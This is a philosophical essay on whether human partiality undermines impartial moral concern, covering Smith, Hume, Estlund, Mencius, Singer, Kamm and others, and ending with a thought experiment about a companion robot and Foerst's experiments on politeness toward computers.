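Two eighteenth-century philosophers knew how partial human sympathy is but did not think this made impartial morality impossible. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, Adam Smith supposes that an earthquake suddenly swallows up China and asks how "a man of humanity" in Europe, with no connection to the country, would react. The man would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and perhaps speculate about the effect on European trade. Then he would return to his business or amusements as calmly as if nothing had happened. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight, but he would snore through the ruin of a hundred million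 people, provided he had never seen them.

Smith then asks whether the same man would sacrifice those hundred million lives to save his finger. He answers that human nature "startles with horror at the thought", and that the world has never produced a villain capable of entertaining it. People often leave this part out when they tell the story as evidence that human beings are selfish.

The man's feelings are the same in both halves of the story, so Smith attributes the refusal to "reason, principle, conscience", which he also calls "the man within". Conscience makes the man see himself as an impartial spectator would, as one of a multitude and no better than anyone else in it. Smith thinks benevolence, which he calls a feeble spark, is too weak to overcome self-love. He adds that the motive behind such a refusal is usually a love of what is honourable and a dread of deserving other people's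 contempt, rather than a love of mankind.

Smith's story is a thought experiment, and his confidence about villains looks misplaced after the twentieth century. The story also tests only whether the man would sacrifice others to protect himself, which is an easier case for conscience than whether he would give up a finger to save people from an earthquake he did not cause. Still, the experiments in which people accepted pain to spare an anonymous stranger suggest that Smith was right in at least some cases, and that ordinary people will do more for strangers than the strength of their everyday feelings would predict.

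Smith does not want people to feel more for the Chinese. He complains about "whining and melancholy moralists" who think that nobody should be happy while others are miserable. He thinks it would be absurd to feel sorrow for everyone who suffers, because for every person in pain there are twenty who are doing tolerably well. He also thinks such sorrow is unattainable, and that those who claim to feel it are mostly pretending. Even if people could feel it, it would make them wretched without helping anyone.

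This last reason depends on a fact about Smith's time. He is discussing people "whom we can neither serve nor hurt", and compares their troubles with those of a world in the moon. A merchant in Edinburgh who heard about a Chinese earthquake months afterwards could do nothing for the survivors, whereas the woman who read about her earthquake within the week was able to help by sending twenty pounds. Smith says that conscience objects to putting ourselves first whenever the happiness or misery of others depends in any respect on our conduct. By that standard, conscience objects in many more cases now that we have cheap travel and bank transfers, although sympathy is no stronger than it was.

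Smith's friend David Hume had already described how people can judge impartially while their sympathies stay partial. He thought that moral approval came from feeling, and he saw a problem with this view. People sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers and more with compatriots than with foreigners, yet they approve of the same virtues in China as in England. A master may feel more affection for a good servant than for Marcus Brutus, the Roman who helped to kill Caesar, but he does not conclude that the servant is more admirable. He knows that he would feel far more for Brutus if he knew both men equally well.

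Hume's explanation is that people correct for their position. A beautiful face gives less pleasure from twenty paces away than from close up, but nobody says that it has become less beautiful. Similarly, people judge someone's character by how he affects those who deal with him, and leave out their own connection to him. Hume calls this taking up a steady and general point of view. Without it, people would constantly contradict one another, because their connections differ, and even themselves, because those connections change as strangers become friends. They could hardly discuss anybody's conduct.

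This is a modest kind of impartiality, since Hume is explaining how people judge characters, not how much they should give away. He also admits that people often correct their judgements without changing their conduct. For example, he says someone may dislike a house because it is inconvenient for its owner and still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. He adds that reason requires impartial conduct, but that people can seldom bring themselves to it.

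If "concern" means counting people in a judgement, Smith and Hume together refute the second premise. People can count strangers this way, and there is evidence for it outside philosophy. Participants in Nagel and Waldmann's experiments did not think a duty to help was weaker just because the victim was further away. But Hume's shilling shows that the argument can be restated as a claim about action. The critic can concede that people judge impartially but say that people cannot bring themselves to act on those judgements.

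### Being unable and being unwilling

Philosophers call the third premise "ought implies can", and most of them accept some version of it. A doctor, for example, cannot have a duty to operate in London and Leeds at the same moment, because nobody could do both. Martin Luther rejected the principle. He argued against Erasmus that God's commands show people what they ought to do without implying that they can do it, and that one purpose of the commands is to show people how badly they need grace. A Lutheran such as Foerst could therefore accept that nobody is able to love every neighbour as the Bible commands, and still regard the command as binding. This reply requires a God who can supply what people lack, so it is not much use to a secular universalist.

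In *Varieties of Moral Personality*, Flanagan (1993) proposes a "principle of minimal psychological realism", which requires moral theorists to make sure that the character, ways of deciding and behaviour they prescribe are possible for creatures like us, or at least that people perceive them as possible. A theory that required a parent to feel no more for her own baby than for any other would presumably violate this principle.

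The principle excludes less than it may seem to, because it concerns what is possible, not what is normal. Flanagan starts his book with moral saints such as Gandhi and Mother Teresa, and anything they did is evidently possible for some human beings. A theory that required everyone to give a tenth of their income to strangers would easily satisfy the principle, since many ordinary religious people have done so.

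But what is possible for Gandhi may not be possible for everyone. The Dish's *Wired To Be Immoral?* (2014) quotes the philosopher Jason Brennan, who says that Singer's willingness to give more to charity than most people doesn't show that everyone could be as willing. Just as some people act from compulsions they can't control, Brennan says, many others may be "unable to be willing" to do what morality would otherwise require. If he is right, the voter's inability to care about foreigners could excuse her from doing anything for them.

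The best reply comes from David Estlund's *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), although he was defending demanding theories of social justice, not universalism. Estlund accepts that people have no duty to do what they are unable to do, but he denies that someone who can't bring herself to do something is unable to do it. On his definition, a person is able to do something if, and only if, she would usually succeed by trying and persisting. I am therefore unable to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, because although I might draw it by luck, trying hard does not make that likely.

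Estlund gives the example of Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road. Bill has no phobia or illness, but he is so selfish that he cannot make himself take the rubbish to the kerb, though he wishes he had more willpower. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that this frees him from the duty not to dump it.

The same test applies to concern for strangers. Suppose Daniel has a thousand pounds he does not need, and a relief agency is collecting for the survivors of the earthquake.

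- **His bank has frozen his account.** He tries all afternoon to send the money and does not give up, but the bank refuses every attempt. He is unable to give, and has no duty to give that day.
- **His account works, but he wants a holiday.** He types in the amount, thinks of the beach and closes the page. He does this every evening for a week and tells his sister that he just can't do it. Had he not given up, the money would have gone. He is able to give.
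- **A preacher tells him to grieve for each of the four thousand dead as he grieved for his brother.** He reads their names and looks at their photographs for a month. He does not give up, and he does not succeed. He is unable to do it.

Daniel could truthfully say "I can't" in all three cases, but he is unable in Estlund's sense only in the cases of the frozen account and the four thousand griefs. The second premise is therefore true if "concern" means feeling, but much less plausible if it means action. Universalists don't require equal feeling, though they do sometimes require equal action. The argument seems sound only to someone who switches between these two meanings.

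Critics can object that Estlund's definition counts people as able to do something even when nothing could get them to try. A woman with a terror of spiders would probably manage to pick one up if she tried and did not give up, so by Estlund's test she can do it, which seems harsh. Estlund sets phobias, addictions and compulsions aside, and allows that some of them may remove a duty. But if they do, she differs from Bill because selfishness is a moral fault and fear of spiders is not, and Estlund's definition of ability does not explain that difference. Southwood (2015), in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, also thinks that Estlund's objection fails, though he believes it points to a better way of resisting the appeal to human nature.

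Estlund could accept most of this. His more basic claim is that motives are themselves open to moral criticism, so it would be odd for moral requirements to depend on them. He asks the reader to imagine a queue of people who all want to know whether selfishness exempts them from their duties. Bill, at the front, is told that it doesn't. Nina and Kim, behind him, have the same excuse and get the same answer. Even if the queue turns out to contain the whole human race, nobody's excuse is any better. Anyone who thinks otherwise would have to say that cruelty would become permissible if it turned out to be natural.

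The comparison with cruelty has limited force because partiality is not always a fault. Estlund doesn't liken loving one's own child more than a stranger's to dumping rubbish. He discusses Plato's proposal that parents hand over their infants for the community to raise, which many could never bring themselves to do. If they may refuse, he says, the reason must be something other than that refusing is natural, such as the value of what they are protecting. A defender of partiality therefore needs more than psychological evidence to show that closeness is a good reason to do more for someone.

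### Theories that leave partial feelings alone

Some utilitarians avoid the conflict by separating what makes an act right from how people should think day to day. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned and feel strongly about, such as keeping promises and looking after their own children. At the critical level, they ask which principles it would be best for people to have, giving everyone's interests equal weight. Hare's "archangel", a being with unlimited knowledge and no bias, could think critically all the time. Human beings are slow, ignorant and prone to fooling themselves in their own favour, so they should mostly rely on their intuitions.

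Children generally do better when particular adults love them than they would if every adult tried to love all children equally. A mother who feeds her own son first is therefore doing what an impartial utilitarian would recommend. This justification doesn't require her to have calculated the benefits, and it would probably be bad for her son if she had.

Peter Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" likewise tries to lead the life with the best results without always aiming at results. Railton's example is Juan, who lives in a different city from his wife, Linda, whom he loves. When she seems low, he makes an extra trip to see her. If he had given the fare to a charity, it could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton accepts that the trip may be the wrong act, since the well would have done more good. But a man who could coldly send the fare to the charity might lack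 the kind of character that does the most good over a lifetime. Juan can therefore do the wrong thing because he has the right character. He would change how he lived if he came to think that his life was not morally defensible.

These theories answer the part of the argument that is about motives, because they no longer require people to think or feel impartially most of the time. They still make demands on action. Favouring one's children is justified only to the extent that it does more good than the alternatives, which is easier to show for reading them a bedtime story than for buying them luxuries. Hare also warned that people fool themselves, and a comfortable person who asks which feelings it would be best to have is somewhat tempted to choose the ones he already has.

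The usual complaint is that such a theory leaves people divided between what moves them to act and what they believe justifies their actions. In "The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories," Michael Stocker imagines a patient recovering in hospital who is delighted when a friend visits. The patient then discovers that the friend came because he thought it was his duty, or because he could think of nobody nearby who needed more cheering up. The patient is rightly disappointed. The visit would have been better if the friend had come simply because he liked the patient, but under the friend's theory, this would not have been the ultimate reason why the visit was right.

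Bernard Williams thought that one person could not keep Hare's two levels of moral thinking apart. A man who loves his wife values her for her own sake, but when he thinks critically, he has to regard that love as a useful device for increasing the general good. A society could keep the levels apart by letting only a few people know the theory, but Williams compared this to colonial officials ruling from Government House.

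Kantians face a similar complaint. If someone may spend an evening with his family only because it keeps him fit to do his duties, much of his life has become a means to morality. Formosa and Sticker try to avoid this by arguing that whatever makes other people's ends worth helping also makes one's own worth pursuing. On this view, a woman may learn the cello because she wants to, without first finding a duty it serves.

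The complaint is strongest against a person who constantly consults his theory, like the friend at the hospital. It is weaker against Juan, who visits Linda because he loves her and whose moral beliefs only limit what he would do for her. Most decent people are divided to that degree. A father may adore his son and still refuse to give him a false alibi for a killing, and nobody concludes that he loves his son only on condition that it serves the public good. Smith's European is divided in the same way, since he lies awake over his finger but would be horrified by the trade that would save it. It is still uncomfortable that, by Juan's own theory, some of his best acts may be wrong. That is a reason to doubt that the right act is always the one that does the most good, but it is not evidence that people are unable to give strangers equal consideration.

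### Duties, blame and teaching

The argument succeeds only in showing that duties of feeling have a limit. Nobody can grieve for four thousand strangers one by one, so nobody has a duty to, and the woman did nothing wrong by crying only for her dog. If Fahmy's reading of Kant is right, she may still have a duty to become less indifferent, because she can work at that.

Duties to act have a limit too, but it is much harder to reach. A surgeon who operates for three days without sleep will become unable to operate, however hard she tries, and a donor who gives away her last savings has nothing more to give. Most people in rich countries stop long before this. When they object that a life of constant giving would leave no room for friends, music or their children, they are saying that morality would demand too much, not that they would be unable to meet its demands. Estlund accepts for the sake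 of argument that a duty can be too demanding, but he insists that this is a judgement about what is valuable in a life, and that people would have to defend it even if everyone found it easy to live like a saint.

Psychology has more bearing on blame. Estlund imagines someone who could save lives by crossing a glass bridge thousands of feet above a canyon but is too afraid of heights to step onto it. She still ought to cross, but her fear probably excuses her to some extent. It would not excuse her if she could cross the same bridge to save a cat, or to save a person of her own race. One way to tell a real excuse from a convenient one is therefore to ask what else the person can bring herself to do. Estlund applies this test to a doctor who cannot bring himself to work four more hours a week to help a dozen more patients, but who would do it for slightly higher pay. Many people's difficulty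 with strangers is more like the doctor's than like the fear of heights. In the card experiments, less than half a dollar made up for the effort of empathising with a stranger, on average.

Estlund thinks that whether a weakness excuses people doesn't depend on how many share it. That seems right in principle, but the number can still be evidence of how hard something is. If nearly everyone who tries to cross a bridge turns back, including people who are brave elsewhere, crossing it is probably harder than it looks to someone who hasn't tried, and critics should be slower to condemn those who fail.

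The largest effect is on what to teach and propose. Estlund borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate, who owes a journal a book review but will never write it if he accepts the job. He ought to accept and write the review, but many philosophers think that, given what he is like, he ought not to accept, because the journal would be better off asking someone else. His laziness affects what the editor should plan for but doesn't cancel his obligation. Similarly, a relief agency would be foolish to budget on the assumption that everyone will give away half their income, even if everyone should.

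A moral teacher also has to consider how her audience will respond. Formosa and Sticker mention the worry that an extremely demanding theory may lead people to give up on morality altogether, or to feel justified in their complacency. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a lecture hall and a church. But a teacher who expects this response has a reason to ask for less than she believes people owe, or to ask for it in a form they can manage. For example, she could ask them to set up a monthly standing order and leave their feelings up to them. Similarly, a voter who says she cannot feel for millions of foreigners as she feels for her family is right, but she can vote for the aid budget without feeling that way.

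## Whether closeness is a moral reason or a bias

If the voter who cannot feel for millions of foreigners became able to, she would still have to decide whether to put her own family first. Nearly everyone favours the people close to them, but that doesn't show whether they should.

It is easy to confuse whether a being has moral status with how much priority it gets over other beings that have it. Suppose a father saves his own daughter from drowning before another girl. If he says the other girl doesn't matter, he is making a false claim about status. If he says she matters just as much but he is not her father, he is making a claim about priority, and the other girl's father could say the same about his own daughter without contradicting him. Universalism rules out only the first claim. Equal consideration is harder to reconcile with saving his daughter first, because it gives both girls'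 lives the same weight no matter who is choosing between them.

People also confuse the questions in the opposite direction when they see someone make great sacrifices for a thing and infer that it must matter for its own sake. Relational accounts of moral status nearly endorse that inference. Most philosophers who defend partiality claim only that relationships affect priority among beings who already matter.

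Defenders of partiality also disagree about whether people are merely permitted to favour those close to them or have a duty to. *The ethics of partiality* (Lange, 2022) treats the permission and the duty as separate issues. If partiality is only permissible, the father would do nothing wrong by saving the other girl and letting his daughter drown. Most people think that would be terrible, so they believe in duties of partiality as well as permissions.

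### Mencius and the Mohists

Chinese philosophers were arguing about this in the fourth century BC. Mozi, the founder of the Mohist school, taught that people should care for others impartially. In *Universal Love II* (Chinese Text Project translation), he tells them to regard other people's states, houses and persons as their own. He argues that this would have good results, because lords who loved one another would not go to war and clans would not rob each other. He lists kind fathers and dutiful sons among the benefits, so he was not asking sons to neglect their fathers.

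Mozi also asks whether a man leaving for war would entrust his parents, wife and children to a friend who cares for everyone impartially or to one who cares only for his own family. He thinks anyone would choose the impartial friend, even someone who mocks impartial care. But a friend who is partial to the man would be a better choice. Even if he chose the impartial friend, that would show only how he wants others to behave.

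Mencius, a follower of Confucius, defended graded love, which is strongest for parents and weaker for people who are less close. His best-known exchange about it is with Yi Zhi, a Mohist who had given his parents a lavish funeral although his school preached thrift. Yi Zhi explained that care should be the same for everyone but begins with one's parents. In the translation quoted in Episode 28 of the Chinese philosophy podcast *This Is the Way*, Mencius asks whether Yi Zhi really believes that people feel the same affection for a neighbour's baby as for their own nephew. He adds that Heaven gives things one source, while Yi Zhi gives them two.

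*Normative Theory in the Mencius* rejects the common reading that the one source is natural love for one's parents and that this love rules out impartial care. It interprets Mencius as accusing the Mohists of combining an attitude that favours particular people with one that includes everybody. If that is the charge, Yi Zhi can reasonably answer that everyone's parents matter equally and that it is most sensible for each person to look after his own.

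Mencius thought that people feel some concern even for strangers. He said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and not because they wanted to please the child's parents. He thought a good person extends such feelings outwards, with affection for relatives, benevolence towards people in general and a more limited kindness towards animals. This is a believable account of how concern develops, but it doesn't show that concern should stay strongest in the family just because it starts there.

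### Noddings, Williams and Scheffler

Modern defenders of partiality have tried to explain why closeness matters morally. Nel Noddings, an American philosopher of education, built an ethics of care on relationships like the one between a mother and her child. In *Caring* (1984), she argued that caring takes two people. One attends to the other's needs, and the other responds to the care, as a baby does by settling in its mother's arms. She concluded that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because they could not respond to her care unless she abandoned people she was already obliged to care for.

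If caring requires a response from the person cared for, as Noddings argued, then people can't care for distant strangers in this sense. But they can still feed a hungry child abroad, who needs food whether or not she has a relationship with the donor. In 1984 Noddings was suspicious of such help because she thought it too easy to send a few dollars and feel satisfied. She later gave more weight to caring about people one will never meet, and treated it as a basis for justice. Her original denial that people are obliged to care for distant strangers is therefore best read as a limit on one kind of care. It leaves open what else people owe them.

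Bernard Williams was interested in what love requires of someone's thoughts. In "Persons, Character and Morality", he considers a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might want the man to reason that she is his wife and that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams says this gives the man "one thought too many", because his wife might reasonably hope that the thought that she is his wife would be enough.

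Williams argued that people have ground projects, commitments that give them a reason to go on living at all. If they had to drop these whenever the total good required it, he thought, they would lose what makes them care about anything, including morality. His example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger gives only limited support for partiality. Both people are in equal danger, so an impartial theory that counts lives allows him to save his wife. If he could save either her or a boat with twenty children in it, and he did not give the children a thought, most people would find that alarming.

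In *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, Samuel Scheffler (1995) asks what duties relationships create and how strong they are. He describes how most people understand these "associative duties". On this view, I should make greater sacrifices to help my brother than to help a stranger. If both need the same help and I can help only one, I should help my brother, perhaps even if the stranger's need is more urgent. Some people also think I may harm someone, or take his property, to get my child something she badly needs, though it would be wrong to do the same for a stranger's child.

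Scheffler does not defend these duties in the lecture, but he begins to in his later essay *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*. He argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake involves seeing it as a source of reasons. If a woman said she treasured an old friendship but saw no more reason to visit that friend in hospital than to visit anyone else on the ward, it would be hard to believe her. So if friendships are worth valuing, people who value them properly will treat friends differently from strangers.

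This is a better argument than any appeal to how people naturally feel, but it holds only if the relationship deserves to be valued. A member of a racist gang may treasure his comrades and believe he has duties to them. *Is there a genuine tension between cosmopolitan egalitarianism and special responsibilities?* (2008) argues, against Scheffler, that no relationship is valuable unconditionally, and that special responsibilities do not really conflict with global equality. Even if the gang's bonds create no duties, it doesn't follow that every conflict goes away, since an ordinary, blameless family still spends money on its children that would do more good elsewhere.

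The lecture also sets out an objection on behalf of people outside a relationship. A, B and C begin as strangers, with equal duties to one another. A and B then join a group that creates duties between its members. C now comes second with both of them, but A and B still have as strong a claim on C as before. A and B already had the pleasures of membership, and their duties to each other give them a further advantage. The objection is stronger still if A and B are also rich. Scheffler notes that many people find it most persuasive against rich nations that look after their own citizens, but he sees no obvious reason why it shouldn't also apply to rich families.

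Lange reports the reply that A and B come to owe each other more without owing C any less. That works when A has enough for both B and C. If A has only one free evening or one seat in a lifeboat, C loses whatever extra B receives. The friendless hermit is in C's position with everybody he meets, so any defence of associative duties should include strong general duties to people like him.

### Godwin's fire and Singer's pond

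William Godwin thought that personal ties should carry no moral weight. In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), he imagines a fire in the palace of Fénelon, the Archbishop of Cambrai, in which a rescuer can save only the archbishop or his chambermaid. Godwin would save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's wife or mother, because Fénelon's writings would benefit thousands of people. He asks what "magic" there is in the pronoun "my" that it should overturn the truth.

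Readers were outraged, and Godwin later gave more weight to family affection. But his example combines the claim that the rescuer's relationship to the maid is irrelevant with the claim that some people's lives are worth more because they are more useful. Someone can give everyone equal consideration without ranking lives by usefulness, and most universalists would. If the archbishop were no more useful than the maid, Godwin's impartial rescuer would have no reason to prefer either, and could save the maid, his mother, without doing wrong.

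In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", Peter Singer imagines a man walking past a shallow pond where a small child is drowning. Singer argues that the man ought to wade in, though he will muddy his clothes, because people ought to prevent something very bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. This principle does not mention distance, so it applies equally to a child on another continent whom a donation could save.

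Singer's example leaves family love alone, since both children are strangers. It challenges people to name a difference between the children that matters. Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant’s Soul*, goes through the usual candidates:

- **The distant child is a foreigner.** But nobody may let a child drown because he happened to be abroad when he came across her.
- **Many other people could help the distant child.** But a crowd standing idle round the pond would not excuse one more person for standing idle.
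- **Aid does not work.** Then people should look for aid that does, unless they can show that all of it fails.

Singer's comparison of distant poverty to a child drowning in a pond leaves out the most serious difference, which is that the pond is a single emergency while poverty continues. A man who ruins his trousers saving the child can then go home, but under Singer's principle a donor must keep giving until the next gift would mean sacrificing something of comparable importance. This is a good reason to look for a limit on how much people are morally required to do. But the limit wouldn't depend on distance, because a man who passed a hundred drowning children every day on his way to work would need it too.

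### Evolution and the authority of intuitions

Many people who consider the pond case keep the intuition that they must save the nearby child but need not donate, even if they cannot justify it. Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene think they can explain why. *Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) starts from Hume's remark that a man loves his children more than his nephews, his nephews more than his cousins and his cousins more than strangers. Hume could not explain this pattern. Genes that make animals favour relatives in proportion to how closely they are related tend to spread, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. Animals that meet repeatedly can also benefit from exchanging favours, which may be the origin of loyalty and gratitude. Concern for every member of the species brings no comparable advantage.

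Greene applies the same kind of explanation to the pond. Our ancestors might well have seen a child drowning in front of them, but they could never save an anonymous stranger far away at a modest cost. He suggests that the pond therefore sets off an emotional response that a charity appeal does not. In his brain-scanning research, dilemmas that were "up close and personal" produced more activity in regions associated with emotion than impersonal ones did. The personal dilemmas included a version of the pond, and the impersonal ones included a donation case. The result fits his explanation, but a difference between two large sets of dilemmas is weak evidence about any particular pair.

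Both men argue that if people have an intuition only because it helped their ancestors to reproduce, they would have it whether or not it was true, so it is poor evidence about what they ought to do. Neither thinks that what evolved is therefore good, and Singer says explicitly that explaining duties to relatives does not justify them.

The philosopher Selim Berker attacked this reasoning in its best-known application, the trolley problem, in which most people would divert a runaway trolley to save five people, killing one, but would not push a man in front of it. Singer suggests that the judgements he trusts do not seem to be the outcome of our evolutionary past. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) finds this hard to believe and points out that evolution also produced the abilities behind those judgements. Mathematical ability presumably has an evolutionary basis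 too, but people do not reject arithmetic for that reason. Berker notes that more careful versions of the argument, by Richard Joyce and Sharon Street, threaten far more than partiality. Joyce concludes that all moral judgements are unjustified, and Street that all value judgements would be if certain realist views of value were true. Both conclusions would apply to equal consideration too.

Berker thinks Greene and Singer have a better argument, which is that the intuitions they distrust respond to morally irrelevant factors. Applied to the pond, the argument is that people react to whether a victim is in front of them, that this doesn't matter morally, and that they should therefore ignore the reaction. But the claim that it doesn't matter morally is itself a moral judgement reached by reflection, as Greene and Singer both accept, and no brain scan or evolutionary history shows it to be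 true. Berker argues that once someone has made this judgement, the science adds nothing to the argument. A defender of partiality can also make the opposite judgement, that impartial intuitions are unreliable because they ignore something important, such as whose child it is.

In notes responding to Berker, Greene thanked him for forcing him to sharpen the moral argument but called his treatment of the scientific evidence extremely misleading. Whoever is right about the scans, Berker's logical point stands. Science is still useful, because people are often wrong about what they are responding to. A donor may believe that he chose a charity for its results and then learn that he chose it for the photograph. He has to judge for himself that photographs don't matter, but without the research he would not have known to apply that judgement.

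The evolutionary argument applies differently to kinship and physical distance. A mother who learns why evolution favoured maternal love does not usually conclude that her love for her son is a mistake. She can point to their history, his dependence on her and what they mean to each other. Someone who learns that he helped one stranger rather than another only because she was nearer has no similar reasons to give. Nagel and Waldmann's experiments suggest that people do not think distance matters once other differences are removed. If so, there may be no intuition about distance alone for an evolutionary explanation to discredit.

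### Kamm's machines

Frances Kamm is one of the few philosophers to argue that physical distance can matter in itself. She agrees that comparing the pond with a charity appeal proves nothing, since the two differ in too many ways. In *Intricate Ethics*, she constructs a pair of cases that differ as little as possible. A traveller in a foreign country knows that many children are drowning, and nobody else can help. She can save one by putting the $500 in her pocket into a machine, which will trigger equipment certain to scoop the child out. In one version the children are close to her, and in the other they are in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks the duty to pay is stronger when they are near.

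This removes nationality, the presence of other helpers and doubts about whether the money will work. It may not remove every other difference, since readers probably imagine hearing the nearby children scream. According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, Kamm trusts her judgement because what is close "looms larger" from a human being's point of view. On her view, morality allows people to act from that point of view and put their own lives first, but those who do so take on strong duties towards whoever is near them.

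This has some appeal as a bargain, but it is hard to see why the duty should depend on physical distance. A woman today may share most of her life with people she telephones and have no relationship with the man dying in the next flat. Nearness also makes things seem larger in ways that nobody treats as a reason to give them more weight, as when a thumb held up to the eye looks larger than the moon. Hume used the example of a beautiful face seen from twenty paces to show how we correct for this effect.

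Kamm also thinks that philosophers have defined the problem too narrowly. In *The new problem of distance in morality* (Kamm, 2012), she describes the standard question as whether people have a stronger duty to help strangers just because they are physically near. But the threat to the strangers, or the means of helping them, can also be near. A traveller might be standing next to a dam that is about to burst over a village a hundred miles downstream, or own the only boat that could reach the villagers, and it would be odd for her to say that the flood was far away.

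If the duty to help depended on nearness, it would have strange results for refugees. The philosopher Anna Hartford points out that the countries most obliged to take them in would be the nearest ones, which are not necessarily those best able to help. Refugees would also have a reason to make dangerous journeys, because getting physically closer to a country would strengthen their claim on it. This is a poor way to decide who should help, because it rewards desperate families for risking drowning even though crossing the sea doesn't change their needs.

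### The dog and the earthquake

The woman who spent two thousand pounds on her dog's last operation gave twenty to the earthquake's survivors. The dog could suffer, so it had moral status, and the dispute is about whether its needs should have come first. On Singer's view, the money would almost certainly have prevented more suffering and death abroad, and the fact that the dog was hers does not change that.

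Her relationship with the dog gave her a duty to look after it that her neighbour did not have, because she had taken it in and for twelve years it had depended on her alone. Noddings also thought that people who take an animal into their homes acquire obligations to it. But a duty to look after a dog does not settle how much to spend on it. She owed it food, company and relief from pain, and a vet could have ended its pain by putting it down, at a fraction of the cost of the operation.

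Mencius defended family love, but he would probably have been less sympathetic to the woman than that defence suggests. In one story, King Xuan of Qi cannot bear the sight of a frightened ox being led to sacrifice, and orders a sheep to be used instead. Mencius explains that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep. He tells the king that this proves he is capable of compassion, then asks why his kindness reaches animals but not his own people. The woman could ask herself a similar question. She may spend much of her money on her own life, and the dog was a large part of it. Their relationship supports giving the dog some priority, but it doesn't obviously support spending a hundred times as much money.

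### A brother and two strangers

Now suppose a man with a small boat can reach either his brother or two strangers before they drown. Williams's example does not help here, because saving the brother means that one more person dies. If all three lives are otherwise alike, an impartial rescuer would save the two strangers. If the man saves his brother, a consequentialist could say, as Railton says of Juan, that he acted wrongly because he has the right character. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* explains that a consequentialist case for favouring relatives creates no genuinely special obligation to them.

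Many people would still save the brother and not think they had done wrong, but very few would save him over two hundred strangers. One simple description of this is that closeness multiplies the weight of a person's interests. If a brother's life counts three times as much to the man as a stranger's, he should save his brother over two strangers but not over four. The number three is invented, and nobody has a good method for finding the right one. But any finite multiplier above one would make closeness a real reason without letting it override everything else.

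The multiplier also depends on the man's role. If he is a coastguard on duty, he should go to the two strangers, because the public gave him the boat to save whomever he can. Similarly, a judge should not try her own son. So even people who believe in partiality treat it as a bias in someone using public power or money.

### A robot and an unknown human

Finally, suppose a widower has lived for ten years with a companion robot that knows his habits and greets him by name but feels nothing. In a fire, he can carry out either the robot or an unconscious electrician he has never met. He should save the electrician, and a theory that implies otherwise is mistaken. Lange lists the question of whether relationships with robots could justify partiality as one of the newer problems in the field, and the main defences of partiality imply different answers.

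| What gives someone priority | Would it favour the robot? |
|---|---|
| Feeling close | Yes |
| A caring exchange, as in Noddings | Yes, if simulated responses complete it |
| A place in one's life projects, as in Williams | Yes, if the widower's life revolves around the robot |
| A valuable relationship, as in Scheffler | Depends on what a relationship requires |
| The other's own value, as in Keller | No |
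| Family first, then people, then animals, as in Mencius | No |

Noddings's account has the most serious problem, because a well-designed robot responds to attention promptly and charmingly, while the unconscious electrician does not respond at all. She could rightly answer that a robot only appears to receive care, since nobody is there to receive it, but then the robot's lack of an inner life is decisive and its responses no longer matter. The projects view has a similar weakness. People can build their lives around almost anything, including a stamp collection, so a place in someone's plans can't by itself justify leaving a man to die.

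A relationship view can exclude the robot by requiring the relationship to be mutual. According to an essay from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Aristotle's highest kind of friendship has to benefit both friends. A robot that feels and wants nothing can't benefit from anything. But requiring every relationship to be mutual is too strict. A woman whose mother has severe dementia may get nothing back from visiting her, but she still has more reason to visit than a stranger does.

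The philosopher Simon Keller's account supports special treatment for the mother but not for the robot. In *Partiality*, Keller (2013) criticizes views that base special treatment on projects or on the value of relationships, and starts instead from the way people matter in their own right. On this view, the relationship explains why the mother's needs fall to her daughter in particular, but the reason to help is the mother herself. The robot has no needs of that kind, so the widower's relationship with it gives him no such responsibility.

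Keller's view is stronger than this result requires. A defender of relationships or projects can add the condition that the other party must have interests, so that things can go well or badly for it. If closeness multiplies the weight of interests, the robot has no claim however large the multiplier, while the electrician has some claim even when the multiplier is smallest. Ten years of companionship could outweigh a stranger's life only if closeness added a reason of its own, whether or not the companion had interests. The condition still includes the dog, the infant and the dementia patient. It also leaves the robot's status open to revision, since a future machine might have interests, and Pasandi and Pasandi would give AI systems some standing without waiting for proof that they do.

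Requiring a robot to have interests before it can have a moral claim also answers a worry about companies that sell companionship. *Why AI ethics is asking the wrong question*, an essay that favours treating AI systems relationally, considers the objection that if obligations arise from interaction, systems designed to create attachment will gain moral leverage they don't deserve. The essay responds by separating companion products from relationships that develop more freely, but that distinction will be hard to apply to the widower, who bought a product and then spent ten years with it. If interests are required, it doesn't matter how his attachment began, because making him fonder of the robot doesn't give it a claim that competes with the electrician's.

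The widower has interests too, and losing the robot would hurt him badly. His friends should take his grief seriously, and he may spend two thousand pounds on repairing the robot, just as he may spend the money on a piano. But he would be doing it for himself. If he had to choose between the repair and a donation to the earthquake's survivors, he could argue that he was allowed to spend the money on himself, but not that he owed the repair to the robot.

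## How people come to care about particular robots

The widower's attachment to his robot is real even if he owes the robot nothing, and nobody had to argue him into it. Foerst thinks that enough interaction could lead most people to accept a machine into their group, and that they would then see it as an equal member. She bases this on two experiments with computers but doesn't say who conducted them.

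People may let machines into their groups without treating them as equals. Someone devoted to their own robot might still not care about other people's robots.

### Politeness to a computer

In Foerst's first example, elementary school teachers and computer specialists try out a deliberately bad teaching program. When the computer they used asks for their opinion, they mostly praise the program. When computers in another room ask, they are less positive but still fairly satisfied. When a human with pen and paper asks, they all say that no school should ever use it. Foerst suggests that they did not want to hurt the first computer's feelings and assumed a kind of kinship between it and the other computers.

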